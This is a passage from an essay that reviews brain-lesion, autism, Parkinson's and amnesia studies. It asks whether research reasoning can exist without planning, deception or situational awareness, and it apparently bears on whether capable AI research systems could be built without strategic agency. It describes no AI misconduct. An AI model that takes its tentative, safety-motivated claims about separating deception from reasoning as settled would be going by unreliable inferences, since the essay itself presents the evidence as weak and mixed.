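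In *Assessing the Problem-Solving Abilities of Patients with Frontal Lobe Lesions* (2006), Hoshino, Goel and colleagues had already found a similar difference in Vietnam veterans, who planned a week in the United States for an Italian couple. Eleven of the veterans had damage on the right and seven on the left. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, and only the men with damage on the right did significantly worse than healthy men.

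The largest of these studies, *Right BA 10 lesions impair performance on real-world planning* (Goel, Gossai and colleagues, 2023), compared 56 Vietnam veterans who had penetrating brain injuries with 14 healthy people. Eighteen of the veterans had damage to right area 10, at the very front of the brain. These men planned trips worse than the healthy group but performed normally on a tower puzzle.

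Like PF, the veterans had difficulty planning because they worked at too concrete a level. Trouble coping with novelty, a popular explanation for the effects of frontal damage, does not account for their difficulty. The 2023 study had everyone plan two trips, one that drew on familiar knowledge and one that did not, and all the groups did better on the familiar trip by about the same amount.

Passing a tower puzzle and failing a travel task is still only a single dissociation, which could arise because the travel task demands more of the same mental resources. *Indeterminacy tolerance as a basis of hemispheric asymmetry within prefrontal cortex* reports evidence against this explanation from a study of logical reasoning. Some problems gave complete information. For example, if Mary is taller than John and John is taller than Angie, then Mary must be taller than Angie. Other problems gave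 incomplete information. If Mary is taller than both John and Angie, nobody can tell whether John is taller than Angie. Patients with left prefrontal damage had trouble only with the complete problems, and patients with right prefrontal damage only with the incomplete ones. This double dissociation suggests that the right prefrontal patients have a specific difficulty with problems that leave the answer open.

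Frontal damage does not always have such effects. Loring and Meador describe KM, a young man with severe epilepsy who had about a third of the frontal lobes removed on both sides. After the surgery, his IQ score rose from 83 to 94, though the second test was a slightly different version. He became pleasant and considerate, served in the army and managed his money adequately. The removed tissue had been diseased since an accident when he was 16, and it may have harmed him more than losing it did. Nobody gave him an open-ended planning test, so he may have had a milder form of PF's problem that did not show in his daily life.

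### What PF lost is part of research

PF could still find hidden rules, revise wrong guesses and choose informative questions, which covers a good deal of research reasoning. But he had lost the ability to develop a vague idea into a solution, which is as important in science as in architecture. It would therefore be misleading to describe him as a man who had research reasoning but could not plan.

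Suppose a doctor suspects that something in the water is making a town ill. This is too vague to test, so she may think about the wells, then the pipes, then the food that people wash in the water, and each thought may suggest the next. Eventually she settles on one well and works out which households should be ill if she is right. PF's results suggest that he could have managed the last step, where the possibilities are clear and the task is to choose between them, but he would probably have had trouble with the earlier ones. He might have fixed on one well immediately, and then on an unrelated theory about the pipes, unable to develop either.

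The other evidence about right prefrontal damage fits this interpretation. These patients find it hard to draw conclusions from incomplete information, which scientists almost always have to do. Chau and colleagues report that people whose injuries include the outer part of the frontal pole, the region that contains area 10, are also poor at analogies. In one test, they saw a set of three letters and had to choose another set with the same abstract pattern, such as the first and last letters sharing a color and size. Analogies like these, between things that look different, are a common source of hypotheses.

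One kind of exploration seems to depend on the same region. People sometimes try an unfamiliar option at random and sometimes because they expect to learn from it, as when they design an experiment. Chau and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used magnetic pulses to inhibit the outer frontal pole. The pulses disrupted exploration aimed at gaining information but left random exploration unchanged.

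In their 1997 study, Goel and colleagues even doubted that their patients had a planning deficit. They thought four known problems could explain the results: poor access to stored knowledge of how events usually unfold, difficulty generalizing from particular cases, difficulty switching from one way of thinking to another, and poor judgment about whether a plan is complete. The last three would also hamper a scientist, who has to generalize from data, abandon a failing approach and decide when the evidence is good enough. If this is right, "planning" names a kind of task rather than a separate ability, and damage that ruins open-ended planning is likely to impair open-ended research too.

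Goel notes that real problems have both ill-structured and well-structured parts. If a colleague supplied a developed idea, a scientist with PF's injury might still do the well-structured parts superbly, such as checking whether a conclusion follows or choosing which of six candidate genes to test first. The scientist would be a valuable research assistant, but the colleague would be doing the part that PF could not.

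## Brain damage that impairs reasoning itself

PF and the errands patients scored well on standard tests but could not organize open-ended work. To rule out a single resource shared by reasoning and planning, researchers also need people who reason badly but plan well.

Such people are hard to find, because someone who reasons badly after a brain injury usually does badly on many other tests too. The neuroscientist John Duncan thinks a loss of fluid intelligence explains much of what goes wrong after frontal damage. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and fluid intelligence tests are especially good at predicting the rest. A patient who loses fluid intelligence should therefore do worse on almost every test of executive functions. Clinicians often take a low score on one of these tests as a sign that the patient has lost that particular function, but Duncan suspects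 that many of these patients have instead lost some fluid intelligence.

### Matching patients and healthy people on fluid intelligence

Roca, Parr and colleagues (2010), in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, tested this idea on 44 patients with frontal damage and 33 healthy people. On the Culture Fair, a fluid intelligence test of geometric puzzles, the patients had an average IQ of 91 and the healthy people 104. The patients also made more errors in card sorting.

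The researchers asked whether patients sorted cards worse than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. Their figures imply that people made about one extra error for every three IQ points they lost. A 13-point gap therefore predicts about 4.3 extra errors, and the patients made 4.9. The groups did not differ significantly after adjusting for fluid intelligence.

Twenty-one of the patients took a wider set of tests, and some of these gave a different result. In the Hotel task, a person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, ideally spending three minutes on each. The task derives from the six-element test, on which the errands patients did badly. In the Faux Pas test, people read stories and say whether a character has accidentally said something hurtful.

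| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Significant difference after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Words produced for three letters | 34 | 42 | No |
| Gambling task (safe choices minus risky ones) | −1 | 14 | No |
| Hotel (seconds away from the ideal division of time) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Faux Pas (correct out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
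| Explaining proverbs (score out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |

If the 21 patients were also 13 IQ points behind, fluid intelligence would account for only about 50 of the 266 extra seconds on the Hotel task. Something else must have impaired how they divided their time. Patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe did worse on the tests where fluid intelligence could not explain the poor scores, which fits where the veterans who planned trips badly were injured.

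Card sorting resembles research and the Hotel task resembles running one's own affairs, so this split seems to support a separation between reasoning and agency. The proverb test weakens that support, because explaining a proverb tests abstract thought and has little to do with pursuing goals, yet it falls on the same side as the Hotel task. Roca and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Hotel, Faux Pas and proverb tests all require people to switch from one context or point of view to another. Scientists must do this too, for example when they stop running an experiment to ask whether it is still the right one.

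Duncan's explanation also works better for some tests than for others. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that frontal patients still produced significantly fewer words for a given letter after researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that word production cannot be reduced to fluid intelligence. Even in card sorting, individual patients can differ from the average. LD, the kitchen aide, could name hardly any sorting rules despite his ordinary fluid intelligence.

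### The multiple-demand network

Duncan and others link fluid intelligence to the multiple-demand network, regions in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Studying people with brain injuries can show whether fluid intelligence depends on these regions, which scans of healthy people cannot establish. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients from an earlier analysis. That analysis had found that the amount of damage to the frontal or parietal lobes predicted how much fluid intelligence a patient had lost, while damage to the temporal lobes did not.

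The patients had not taken these tests before their injuries, so the researchers had to estimate how much each patient's score had dropped. They predicted the original score from the patient's age and a test of learned knowledge, which brain damage affects less, and subtracted this prediction from the actual score. They used scans of healthy people to map the multiple-demand network and the language network, which lie side by side in the frontal lobes, and calculated how much of each patient's injury fell within each network.

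Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage to the language network did not. After adjustment for fluid intelligence, damage to the language network predicted that patients would produce fewer words for a given letter, while damage to the multiple-demand network did not. This is a double dissociation, but the effects are small. The correlation between damage to the multiple-demand network and lost fluid intelligence was −0.30, so the damage accounted for only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients.

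A later study gives more vivid evidence that reasoning can be separated from language. Kean et al. (2026) tested people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language*, reports that two of these patients worked out the hidden rule in 76 and 98 per cent of problems, about as well as 40 healthy adults. In ordinary life, language and reasoning seem at least as closely linked as reasoning and planning, so these results are a reason to doubt that abilities are inseparable just because they seem linked. But both patients had learned to reason while they still had language, and the study leaves open whether a child could do so without it. Likewise, evidence that research reasoning can exist without strategic agency would not show that it can be acquired without it.

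Duncan's theory of the multiple-demand network makes it harder to separate reasoning from planning. Some patients with major frontal damage show goal neglect, meaning they understand the rules of a task but don't follow them. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (2012) sets out Duncan's view that the network builds a "mental program", assembling what a person needs for each step of a task in turn. Solving a puzzle and carrying out a series of steps towards a goal would then depend on the same network. Losing all of it would impair planning as well as reasoning, at least for plans that take minutes rather than months.

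### Why patients fail everyday tasks

Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, looked for what the Hotel task measures that fluid intelligence tests don't. They gave 32 patients and 30 healthy people a shorter version of the task, with three jobs and nine minutes. They also asked the participants about decisions in stories from everyday life. Since a patient in the Hotel task may simply become too absorbed in one job, they also tested how well participants could switch to a new task after a long time on another.

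The patients did worse on all three tasks. In the Hotel task, they missed the ideal division of time by 335 seconds, compared with 158 for the healthy people. They also took about 10.5 seconds rather than 7 to answer questions about the stories. Neither fluid intelligence nor damage to the default mode network explained these differences. This network is a set of regions active when people daydream or think about themselves, and the researchers had thought it might place a task in its wider context.

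If all three tasks depended on one planning ability, patients who did badly on one should have done badly on the others, but there was hardly any such relationship. The worst affected patients had injuries scattered across the brain. Even among those with only frontal damage, the injuries were not concentrated at the front of the frontal lobes, unlike in Roca and colleagues' study, though this group had only 14 patients. Smith and colleagues conclude that everyday tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine so many processes, any of which can go wrong. Goel and colleagues had suspected something similar in 1997 when they doubted that their patients had a planning deficit at all.

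If that is right, a person can lose the ability to manage everyday tasks in many ways, and there may be no single planning component for an injury to remove. That would be a reason to doubt that a system can be made safe by finding and disabling such a component.

The same study gives weak evidence that damage to the multiple-demand network can impair reasoning without impairing everyday planning, which would be the missing half of the double dissociation. Patients with more damage to this network had lower fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.53, but they did not do significantly worse on the Hotel task.

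The correlations don't establish this, however. Trouble on the Hotel task had a correlation of 0.23 with network damage and −0.34 with fluid intelligence. If the damage affected the Hotel task only by lowering fluid intelligence, the expected correlation between damage and trouble on the task would be about 0.18 (−0.34 × −0.53), close to the observed 0.23. The results fit a small direct harm to planning at least as well as none, and 32 patients are too few to tell the difference.

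### Analogies and deductions after frontal damage

Fluid intelligence tests measure reasoning in general, whereas science uses particular kinds of inference, such as analogy and deduction. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested both in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, by far the largest study of its type. They recruited 247 patients with damage on only one side of the brain. The main comparisons included 102 patients with mostly frontal injuries, 74 with injuries further back, and 81 healthy people, though not everyone took both tests.

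The analogy test had 24 questions. In each, people looked at a group of colored numbers and chose which of two other groups followed the same abstract rule. For example, 1-2-3 matches 5-6-7 because both increase, while 6-5-7 does not. Harder questions matched a pattern in one feature, such as color, with the same pattern in another, such as size.

The deduction test also had 24 questions. Each gave two comparisons between people, such as who was braver, and asked whether a third comparison followed from them. In six questions, the first two comparisons left the order of two people open, so the third did not follow.

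| Percentage correct | Healthy people | Damage further back | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 79 | 77 | 73 | 63 |
| Deductions with the order settled | 85 | 82 | 79 | 75 |
| Deductions with the order left open | 76 | 71 | 66 | 48 |

Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would give a score of about 50 per cent. On analogies, patients with right frontal damage scored 13 points above this level and healthy people scored 29 points above it. On deductions with the order left open, these patients did no better than guessing. Poor eyesight or confusion about the format can't explain their low analogy scores, because the same patients got 96 per cent right when they only had to match groups by appearance.

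These results change how the evidence about PF and the trip planners should be interpreted. In the earlier study of logical reasoning, patients with left prefrontal damage had trouble with one kind of problem, and patients with right prefrontal damage had trouble with the opposite kind. Mole and colleagues confirm that right frontal damage causes difficulty with incomplete information. But when the order was settled, they found no significant difference between patients with left and right frontal damage. They also note that over two thirds of the patients in the earlier study had penetrating head injuries, which often cause widespread damage that ordinary scans miss. The double dissociation in that study is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed.

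Trouble with uncertainty doesn't explain the analogy scores either, since every analogy question had a definite answer. Mole and colleagues suggest that people with right frontal damage have difficulty keeping several new ideas in mind at once. Planning a week in Italy for two strangers with different interests surely requires this too. If they are right, the same loss could make someone bad at both planning trips and solving analogies, as the shared-resource explanation proposes. The study did not test planning, so it cannot show whether any of these patients planned well despite their poor reasoning.

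### A dispute over location

The parts of the brain that mattered for analogies and deductions were very similar to those that mattered for Raven's matrices, and nearly all of them were in the right frontal lobe. This is hard to reconcile with the multiple-demand network, which lies on both sides of the brain and includes parts of the parietal lobes. Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) had already argued for a right frontal network in *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*. But 116 of the 181 patients who completed Raven's matrices for the later study had also been in the earlier one. Among the newly recruited patients, the 14 with right frontal damage still scored lower on average (5.6) than the 10 with left frontal damage (7.3).

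Mole and colleagues also mapped individual injuries and found that regions towards the back of the brain made very little difference. This helps answer a possible objection from defenders of the multiple-demand network, that a normal average for patients with damage there proves little because most such damage misses the network.

Other studies place the same abilities in the left frontal lobe. *Reasoning by analogy requires the left frontal pole* (Urbanski and colleagues, 2016) examined 27 patients with frontal damage and found that injuries near the front of the left frontal lobe impaired reasoning by analogy. Mole and colleagues object that too few of those patients had damage in several other frontal areas for a fair comparison. They also describe a 2009 study by the neuropsychologist Carlo Reverberi in which left frontal damage impaired deduction and right frontal damage did not. That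 study included only eight patients with right frontal damage and no questions that left the answer open. Reverberi, Baggio and Cherubini also published a commentary on the 2025 study, *What's left to explain and what's right to conclude about the neurocognition* (2025).

The type of deduction may explain some of the disagreement. Kean et al. scanned healthy adults while they judged syllogisms, in which a conclusion about categories may or may not follow from two premises. The multiple-demand network was active when people looked for a hidden rule but not when they judged syllogisms, which used other regions. MIT's McGovern Institute, which reported the results, called this surprising because many scientists had expected the network to be important for logic. If rule-finding and deduction depend on different brain regions, a patient could lose one ability and keep the other. Reasoning would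 then consist of separate abilities, as planning appears to.

### Having an idea and recognizing it

*Generation and recognition of abstract rules in different frontal lobe subgroups* (Reverberi, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2005) tested two parts of rule-finding separately in 46 patients with frontal lobe damage. One test required patients to produce hypotheses about a rule, and the other required them only to recognize the rule. Patients with damage to the outer side of the left frontal lobe did badly at producing hypotheses but recognized rules normally. Those with damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe performed normally on both tests.

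The researchers had predicted this result, which makes it more convincing than a pattern they noticed afterwards. But they had also expected patients with damage near the midline to do well, and these patients had trouble producing hypotheses too.

A related study used the Brixton test, another rule-finding task, with 40 patients and 43 healthy people. Damage to the outer left frontal lobe again made people worse at finding rules, and neither poor memory nor impulsiveness explained their errors. Patients with damage on the outer right side made about as many errors overall as healthy people, but three times as many of a kind that suggests they were not keeping track of their own responses. Someone with this injury might have good hypotheses but fail to notice when an answer no longer matched them.

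Frontal damage can even help with certain problems. In another study from 2005, Reverberi's team asked people to correct false matchstick sums by moving one match. The hardest sums required turning the plus sign into a second equals sign. Patients with damage to the outer frontal lobes solved these more often than healthy people did. Healthy people seem to rule out such a strange move without considering it, and an injury can weaken that habit. Scientists sometimes have to abandon an assumption that others take for granted, so someone who is worse at controlling their own thinking need not be worse at every part of research.

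### The nearest approach to a double dissociation

Roca and colleagues observe that among executive functions "strong double dissociations are the exception rather than the rule." For self-started goal pursuit, the case is fairly good. LD and the travelling salesman reasoned at an ordinary level with little initiative, and one of the patients with damage to the globus pallidus had executive problems but kept his self-activation. For planning, the best evidence comes from putting together studies of different people:

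| | Producing hypotheses | Planning a trip |
|---|---|---|
| Left frontal damage | Impaired | About normal |
| Right frontal damage | About normal | Impaired |

A single shared resource could not explain this pattern if it came from one group of patients, but different patients took the hypothesis and trip-planning tests, and nobody has yet given both tests to the same large group. The evidence that left frontal damage spares trip planning comes from groups of five and seven patients, so a moderate impairment could easily have been missed. Those patients' injuries may also have been in a different part of the left frontal lobe from the injuries that stop people producing hypotheses.

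Even a clear result would not separate all of research reasoning from planning. People with right frontal damage may still produce hypotheses in a simple rule-finding test, but Mole and colleagues found in a much larger study that they are poor at analogies and at noticing when a conclusion does not follow. The evidence so far suggests that an injury that ruins open-ended planning often impairs some parts of research reasoning and leaves others intact.

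## Scientists with impaired social inference and patients who find lying hard

Planning is hard to separate from research because scientists have to plan their experiments. Deception looks easier to separate, since a chemist can study a reaction without misleading anyone. The human evidence comes mainly from scientists who have trouble inferring what other people think or feel, and from people with Parkinson's disease, who have a reputation for honesty.

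### What a lie requires

A lie requires an intention to deceive (Harada, 2009), so someone who says "Tuesday" when they mean "Thursday" has said something false but has not lied. Lying usually takes a model of what the other person believes, the ability to hold back the true answer, and a motive.

Suppose an employee drops a company laptop and tells her manager that it arrived broken. She has to know that the manager didn't see it arrive, avoid mentioning the fall, and care enough about escaping blame to take the risk. *The guilty brain* (Mameli, Scarpazza and colleagues, 2016) lists further steps, including making up the false version and watching whether the listener believes it. *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* (Ponsi, Scattolin and colleagues, 2021) adds counterfactual thinking, the ability to imagine how things might have been.

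Scientists already use some of the abilities that deception requires. They think counterfactually whenever they ask what would have happened to a patient without the drug. Mathematicians and physicists have much less use for a model of what other people believe, so that seems to be the part of deception a researcher could most likely do without.

Different lies also draw on different abilities. Morgan (2009) measured how much longer people took to lie than to tell the truth. Some lies were part of a rehearsed story, some were part of a story invented on the spot, and others were isolated lies about oneself or another person. A different set of scores on basic cognitive tests predicted the delay for each kind. An injury could therefore make some lies harder without affecting others.

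### A mathematician who misread faces

*A mathematician, a physicist and a computer scientist with Asperger syndrome* (Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues, 1999) describes three people with exceptional academic ability. Asperger syndrome was a diagnosis for autistic people who had normal or high intelligence and had learned to speak at the usual age. Doctors now classify it as part of autism spectrum disorder.

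One of the three was a professor of mathematics who had won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject. The other two were university students, one of physics and one of computer science. Steve Farrar reported in *Times Higher Education* that the physics student could recite pi to 37 decimal places when he was ten. According to *Think Different?* (2001), an interview with the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen, the student also won olympiads in physics and mathematics throughout his teens.

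All three people did badly when the researchers showed them photographs of eyes and asked what the person in each photograph was thinking or feeling. They could easily tell from the same photographs whether the person was a man or a woman, so poor eyesight or a general difficulty with faces can't explain the result. They also took tests of executive function and of folk physics, the everyday understanding of how objects behave. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend, is independent of IQ, executive function and reasoning about the physical world.

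The executive test matters because some researchers think that autistic people's social difficulties are part of a broader problem with executive functions, a view that Baron-Cohen (1999) disputes. If that were true of these three people, they should have done badly on the executive test too.

A shared resource doesn't easily explain the results either. Reading faces would have to demand more of some general ability than advanced mathematics does, yet most people read faces well and will never prove an important theorem. The professor is far better at mathematics than an ordinary adult but worse at reading faces, so their scores cross over, as those of patients P and Q did in the worked example. That example also raised the worry that only weak reasoners could lack an ability that belongs to strategic agency, but the professor, a Fields Medallist, is not a weak reasoner.

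Differences in practice are a more serious alternative explanation. A child who finds people confusing may spend thousands of hours on mathematics and very few studying faces. One general ability to learn could then produce both scores. *Studies of Theory of Mind*, which reports experiments on children with Asperger syndrome, notes that skill with people and skill with objects might be independent or inversely related. We would expect an inverse relation if time spent practicing one skill leaves a child less time for the other.

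### Research ability without an adult injury

These cases bear more directly on the question than any of the brain-injured patients' cases, because the mathematician did original research despite his difficulty with faces. The two students had advanced training, which is weaker evidence than a record of discoveries.

Autism also begins early in development, whereas most of the brain-injured patients had learned to reason before their injuries. If the mathematician had trouble reading other people from childhood, he became an outstanding researcher without ever having that ability in its usual form. This is the best human evidence for the acquisition claim, although it concerns only one contributor to deception. The evidence holds even if practice explains the results, because he still learned to do mathematics at the highest level without learning to read faces well.

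Generalizing from these three people to scientists as a whole would be a mistake. In a separate study that Farrar describes, Baron-Cohen's team used a questionnaire that scores autistic traits from 0 to 50.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cambridge biology students | 14.9 |
| Cambridge medical students | 15.4 |
| General public | 16.4 |
| Cambridge engineering students | 17.9 |
| Cambridge physical science students | 19.6 |
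| Cambridge computer science students | 21.1 |
| Cambridge mathematics students | 21.5 |
| UK Mathematics Olympiad winners | 24.5 |
| Adults with Asperger syndrome | 35.8 |

Even the olympiad winners scored closer to the general public than to the adults with Asperger syndrome, and the biologists scored below the public. The questionnaire also covers attention to detail and repetitive behavior, so a mathematician can get a high score without trouble understanding people.

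### What the eyes test leaves out

Three people are enough to support an existence claim, provided they really lacked the ability in question. Whether they did is doubtful.

The eyes test measures how well someone matches an expression to a word, which depends partly on vocabulary and on recognizing emotions. It doesn't require working out what another person believes, the part of theory of mind that a liar needs most. The employee with the broken laptop has to know what her manager saw, but she doesn't have to tell from his eyes whether he is wistful or bored. Another weakness is that nobody knows what the people in the photographs were thinking, so the "correct" word is the one a panel of judges agreed on.

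Baron-Cohen (2000), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Autism*, wrote that studies had confirmed most of the wider theory's predictions of selective difficulties with theory of mind. Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Remi Yergeau reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their 2019 review, *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*. They argued that many autistic people pass the tests, many non-autistic people fail them, and some of the original findings did not replicate. They also found that different theory-of-mind tests often fail to correlate with one another or to predict social behavior. If they are right, a low score on the eyes test reveals little about whether the mathematician could model another person's beliefs.

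The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed another interpretation in 2012, the double empathy problem. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other because their experiences differ, and that researchers had blamed only one side. On this view, the mathematician might read other autistic people well, and the judges who chose the correct words might read him badly. He would then have a good theory of mind that fits non-autistic people poorly.

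Even the evidence for Baron-Cohen's theory often describes a delay rather than a permanent absence. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that a typical four-year-old understands deception and knows that people can have mistaken beliefs. Most autistic children learn about mistaken beliefs later, and they tend to assume that everyone is telling the truth. Children with Asperger syndrome are also about three years late in learning what might hurt another person's feelings. A child who assumes that others are truthful may still be able to deceive them.

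Autistic adults can plan and lie. Some may lie less often or less smoothly than other people, but the eyes test can't establish that they are unable to lie. The mathematician must also have chosen problems and worked on them for years, which requires planning and pursuing goals on one's own initiative. The three cases therefore show that an outstanding researcher can be poor at one kind of social inference, but not that a researcher can lack strategic agency, or even that these three people could not deceive.

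### Telling patients to lie

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and respond to rewards. The loss affects the basal ganglia, the same structures that were injured in many of the people with auto-activation deficit. For about a century, doctors have described people with Parkinson's as serious, industrious and unusually honest.

Abe, Fujii and colleagues (2009), in *Do parkinsonian patients have trouble telling lies?*, suspected that parkinsonian patients had difficulty lying rather than chose to be honest. They compared 32 patients with 20 healthy people. According to Abe's *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report*, participants memorized 48 photographs of living things and objects, then saw these again along with 48 new ones. Four people appeared on video in random order and asked whether the participant had seen each picture.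 Participants had to tell the truth to three of the questioners and always lie to the fourth.

The patients were significantly worse at lying than the healthy people. The researchers also scanned the patients at rest to measure how much glucose their brains used. Patients who had more trouble lying tended to have lower activity in two areas: the upper outer part of the left prefrontal cortex and the front of the right prefrontal cortex. Ponsi and colleagues report that the severity of the patients' cognitive problems could not explain the result.

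The task left out much of what defines lying. Participants fooled nobody, had nothing to gain, and did not need to think about what the questioner, a face on a screen, believed. They had to recognize the questioner, remember the rule for that person, recall whether they had seen the picture, and then give the opposite answer. A patient could fail because they struggled to follow a changing rule, even if they had no particular difficulty deceiving people.

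Ponsi and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to testing deception. In the Spy Model Task, people have to plan how to deceive someone else, and Parkinson's patients did poorly. Other researchers found that these patients also have trouble imagining alternatives to what happened. This is better evidence of reduced capacity to deceive, but research also involves imagining alternatives, so patients who struggle to invent a false story may also have trouble coming up with a hypothesis.

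Parkinson's patients are a poor example of intact reasoning. The disease often impairs card sorting and word production, even at an early stage. The studies of lying at most screened for dementia or excluded patients who had it, and not having dementia is a much lower standard than being able to do research.

### Giving patients a reason to lie

People who have difficulty lying on instruction have a reduced capacity to lie. Whether they lie when it would benefit them is a question of propensity. Abe, Kawasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Do Patients With Parkinson's Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?*, tested this propensity in another 32 patients and 20 healthy people.

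Each participant privately predicted whether a star would appear on the left or right of a screen, saw where it appeared, and then reported whether the prediction had been correct. After 20 rounds, anyone who had claimed more correct predictions than the average past participant won a book coupon worth 500 yen, about five dollars. Nobody could check the predictions, but an honest person should report being right about half the time.

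The healthy people claimed to be right 63.3 per cent of the time, or nearly 13 times out of 20. The patients claimed 51.7 per cent, which is about what honest guessing would produce. The researchers also looked for individuals who claimed at least 15 correct predictions, a score unlikely to be luck. They found four among the healthy people and one among the patients. An honest person has about a 2 per cent chance of guessing that well, and a group of 32 honest people has roughly an even chance of containing one, so the patient may have been lucky.

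Cheating in this task is easy because it only takes saying "yes" more often. Patients with lower scores on a short test of frontal function did not claim fewer wins, which they might have done if they had wanted to cheat but couldn't manage it. Abe and colleagues think the patients were less tempted because Parkinson's had dulled their response to rewards. They propose that the disease reduces lying by making patients want to cheat less and find it harder when they try.

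The Parkinson's patients who squeezed a hand grip for money did respond to the amount on offer, which is a reason for some doubt. A book coupon may have been too small a prize, or the patients may have cared more about thinking of themselves as honest, a possibility Abe and colleagues also raise. The patients were taking their usual medication, which the researchers concede might explain the whole effect.

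### When the same disease makes people less honest

Ponsi and colleagues found reports of unusually dishonest patients as well as unusually honest ones. Some people with Parkinson's develop compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, often linked to drugs that raise dopamine activity. In one study, patients with a gambling disorder scored higher on questionnaire scales related to lying than patients without one. A patient with a related disease and a history of addiction tried to hide his compulsive behavior.

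Ponsi and colleagues favor a motivational explanation. Too little dopamine activity in the reward system makes a prize less attractive, so the patient has little reason to cheat. Too much makes the prize more attractive, so the patient lies to get it or to hide what they have done. They cite scans in which patients with compulsive gambling released more dopamine than other patients when they won.

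The evidence for dishonesty is weaker than the evidence for honesty. The honest patients took part in experiments where they could lie, whereas the reports of dishonesty come mostly from personality questionnaires. The lie scales on these questionnaires typically detect people who describe themselves as implausibly virtuous, which someone can do without lying much in daily life. Nobody has yet tested compulsive gamblers with Parkinson's on the star-prediction task.

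If the motivational explanation is right, many patients are honest because they don't want the reward very much. A patient whose medication makes money more exciting could then start to cheat without learning anything new about deception. Honesty that came from a real loss of capacity would be more durable, because someone who can't keep a false story straight will tell it badly however large the prize is.

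People who are reluctant to lie may still act selfishly or strategically in other ways. In hypothetical dilemmas that involved strong emotions, Parkinson's patients chose the selfish option more often than healthy people did. A study of people with damage to the basal ganglia found that they could still learn to play strategically against a competitor.

### Lying and reasoning in the frontal lobes

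The two prefrontal areas that Abe and colleagues linked to lying in 2009 roughly overlap with areas where damage impaired hypothesis-making (on the left) and analogies and trip planning (on the right). Such rough overlap is weak evidence that lying and reasoning use the same mechanisms, because the prefrontal cortex is large and its networks for language and for difficult problems lie side by side but have different functions. The 2009 result is also a correlation across 32 people with a disease that affects many parts of the brain. Researchers would need to test lying, analogies and hypothesis-making in the same patients to see whether these abilities fail together.

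Scans of healthy people provide a more general reason to expect shared machinery. Scientific American's *The Art of Lying* describes a 2001 experiment by the neuroscientist Sean Spence. People answered questions about their daily routine, lying or telling the truth depending on the color of the text. They took longer to lie, and studies like this one have led researchers to think that lying generally takes more effort than telling the truth. Ponsi and colleagues cite two analyses of many such studies, and both found more frontal activity when people lied.

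Farah (2014) asks whether such activity comes from deception itself or from something else the tasks share. It could come from the effort of overriding a habitual answer, which people also do when they abandon an old sorting rule or a favorite hypothesis. Removing that kind of control from a mind would make it worse at both lying and research.

Deception seems to use more of the brain in a social setting. One analysis that Ponsi and colleagues cite found extra activity during interactive tasks in several areas, including the region where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet. Scientists often associate this region with thinking about what other people believe. This fits the idea that lying combines general control, which research also needs, with social knowledge that a mathematician can largely do without.

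Other researchers need that knowledge. An economist who studies bargaining has to work out what each side believes about the other. A doctor who designs a placebo trial has to anticipate what patients will believe about their pills and keep them from finding out which pill they got.

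## Amnesia and knowing one's own situation

Anyone who pursues a long-term aim among other people has to keep track of their own situation as well as what the others believe. They need to know who they are, what has happened to them and what is likely to happen next. Memory of one's own life seems an obvious source of this knowledge. Some people with amnesia have lost that memory, and their cases help to show how much situational awareness depends on it.

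### What K.C. lost and what he kept

The most important case is Kent Cochrane, a Toronto man known in the scientific literature as K.C. In October 1981, when he was 30, a motorcycle accident left him unconscious for three days. Afterwards he could hardly retain anything new, and Tulving, Schacter and colleagues reported in *Priming of Semantic Autobiographical Knowledge* (1988) that he did not remember a single event from any time of his life.

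K.C. had lost his episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through. He kept most of his semantic memory, the knowledge of facts, including facts about himself. He knew that he had visited New Orleans as a student and that his brother had died. *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020) reports that when researchers showed him family photographs, he could name the people he had known before the accident but couldn't recall anything about the occasions in the pictures.

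His test results, which come from Kwan (2015), in *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time*, show how selective the loss was:

| Test | K.C.'s result |
|---|---|
| IQ | 99 (the average is 100) |
| Card sorting | All 6 stages completed |
| Naming pictured objects | 57 out of 60 |
| Copying a complex drawing | 36 out of 36 |
| Reproducing the drawing after a delay | Below the 1st percentile |
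| Recalling a story after a delay | Below the 1st percentile |

K.C. passed the card-sorting test that the professor with auto-activation deficit had failed. He also scored normally on tests of abstract reasoning, though he listed few words beginning with a given letter. A person can evidently do these parts of research reasoning without remembering their past. A whole research project would have been harder, because K.C. would have forgotten each day's results by the next day and needed very good notes.

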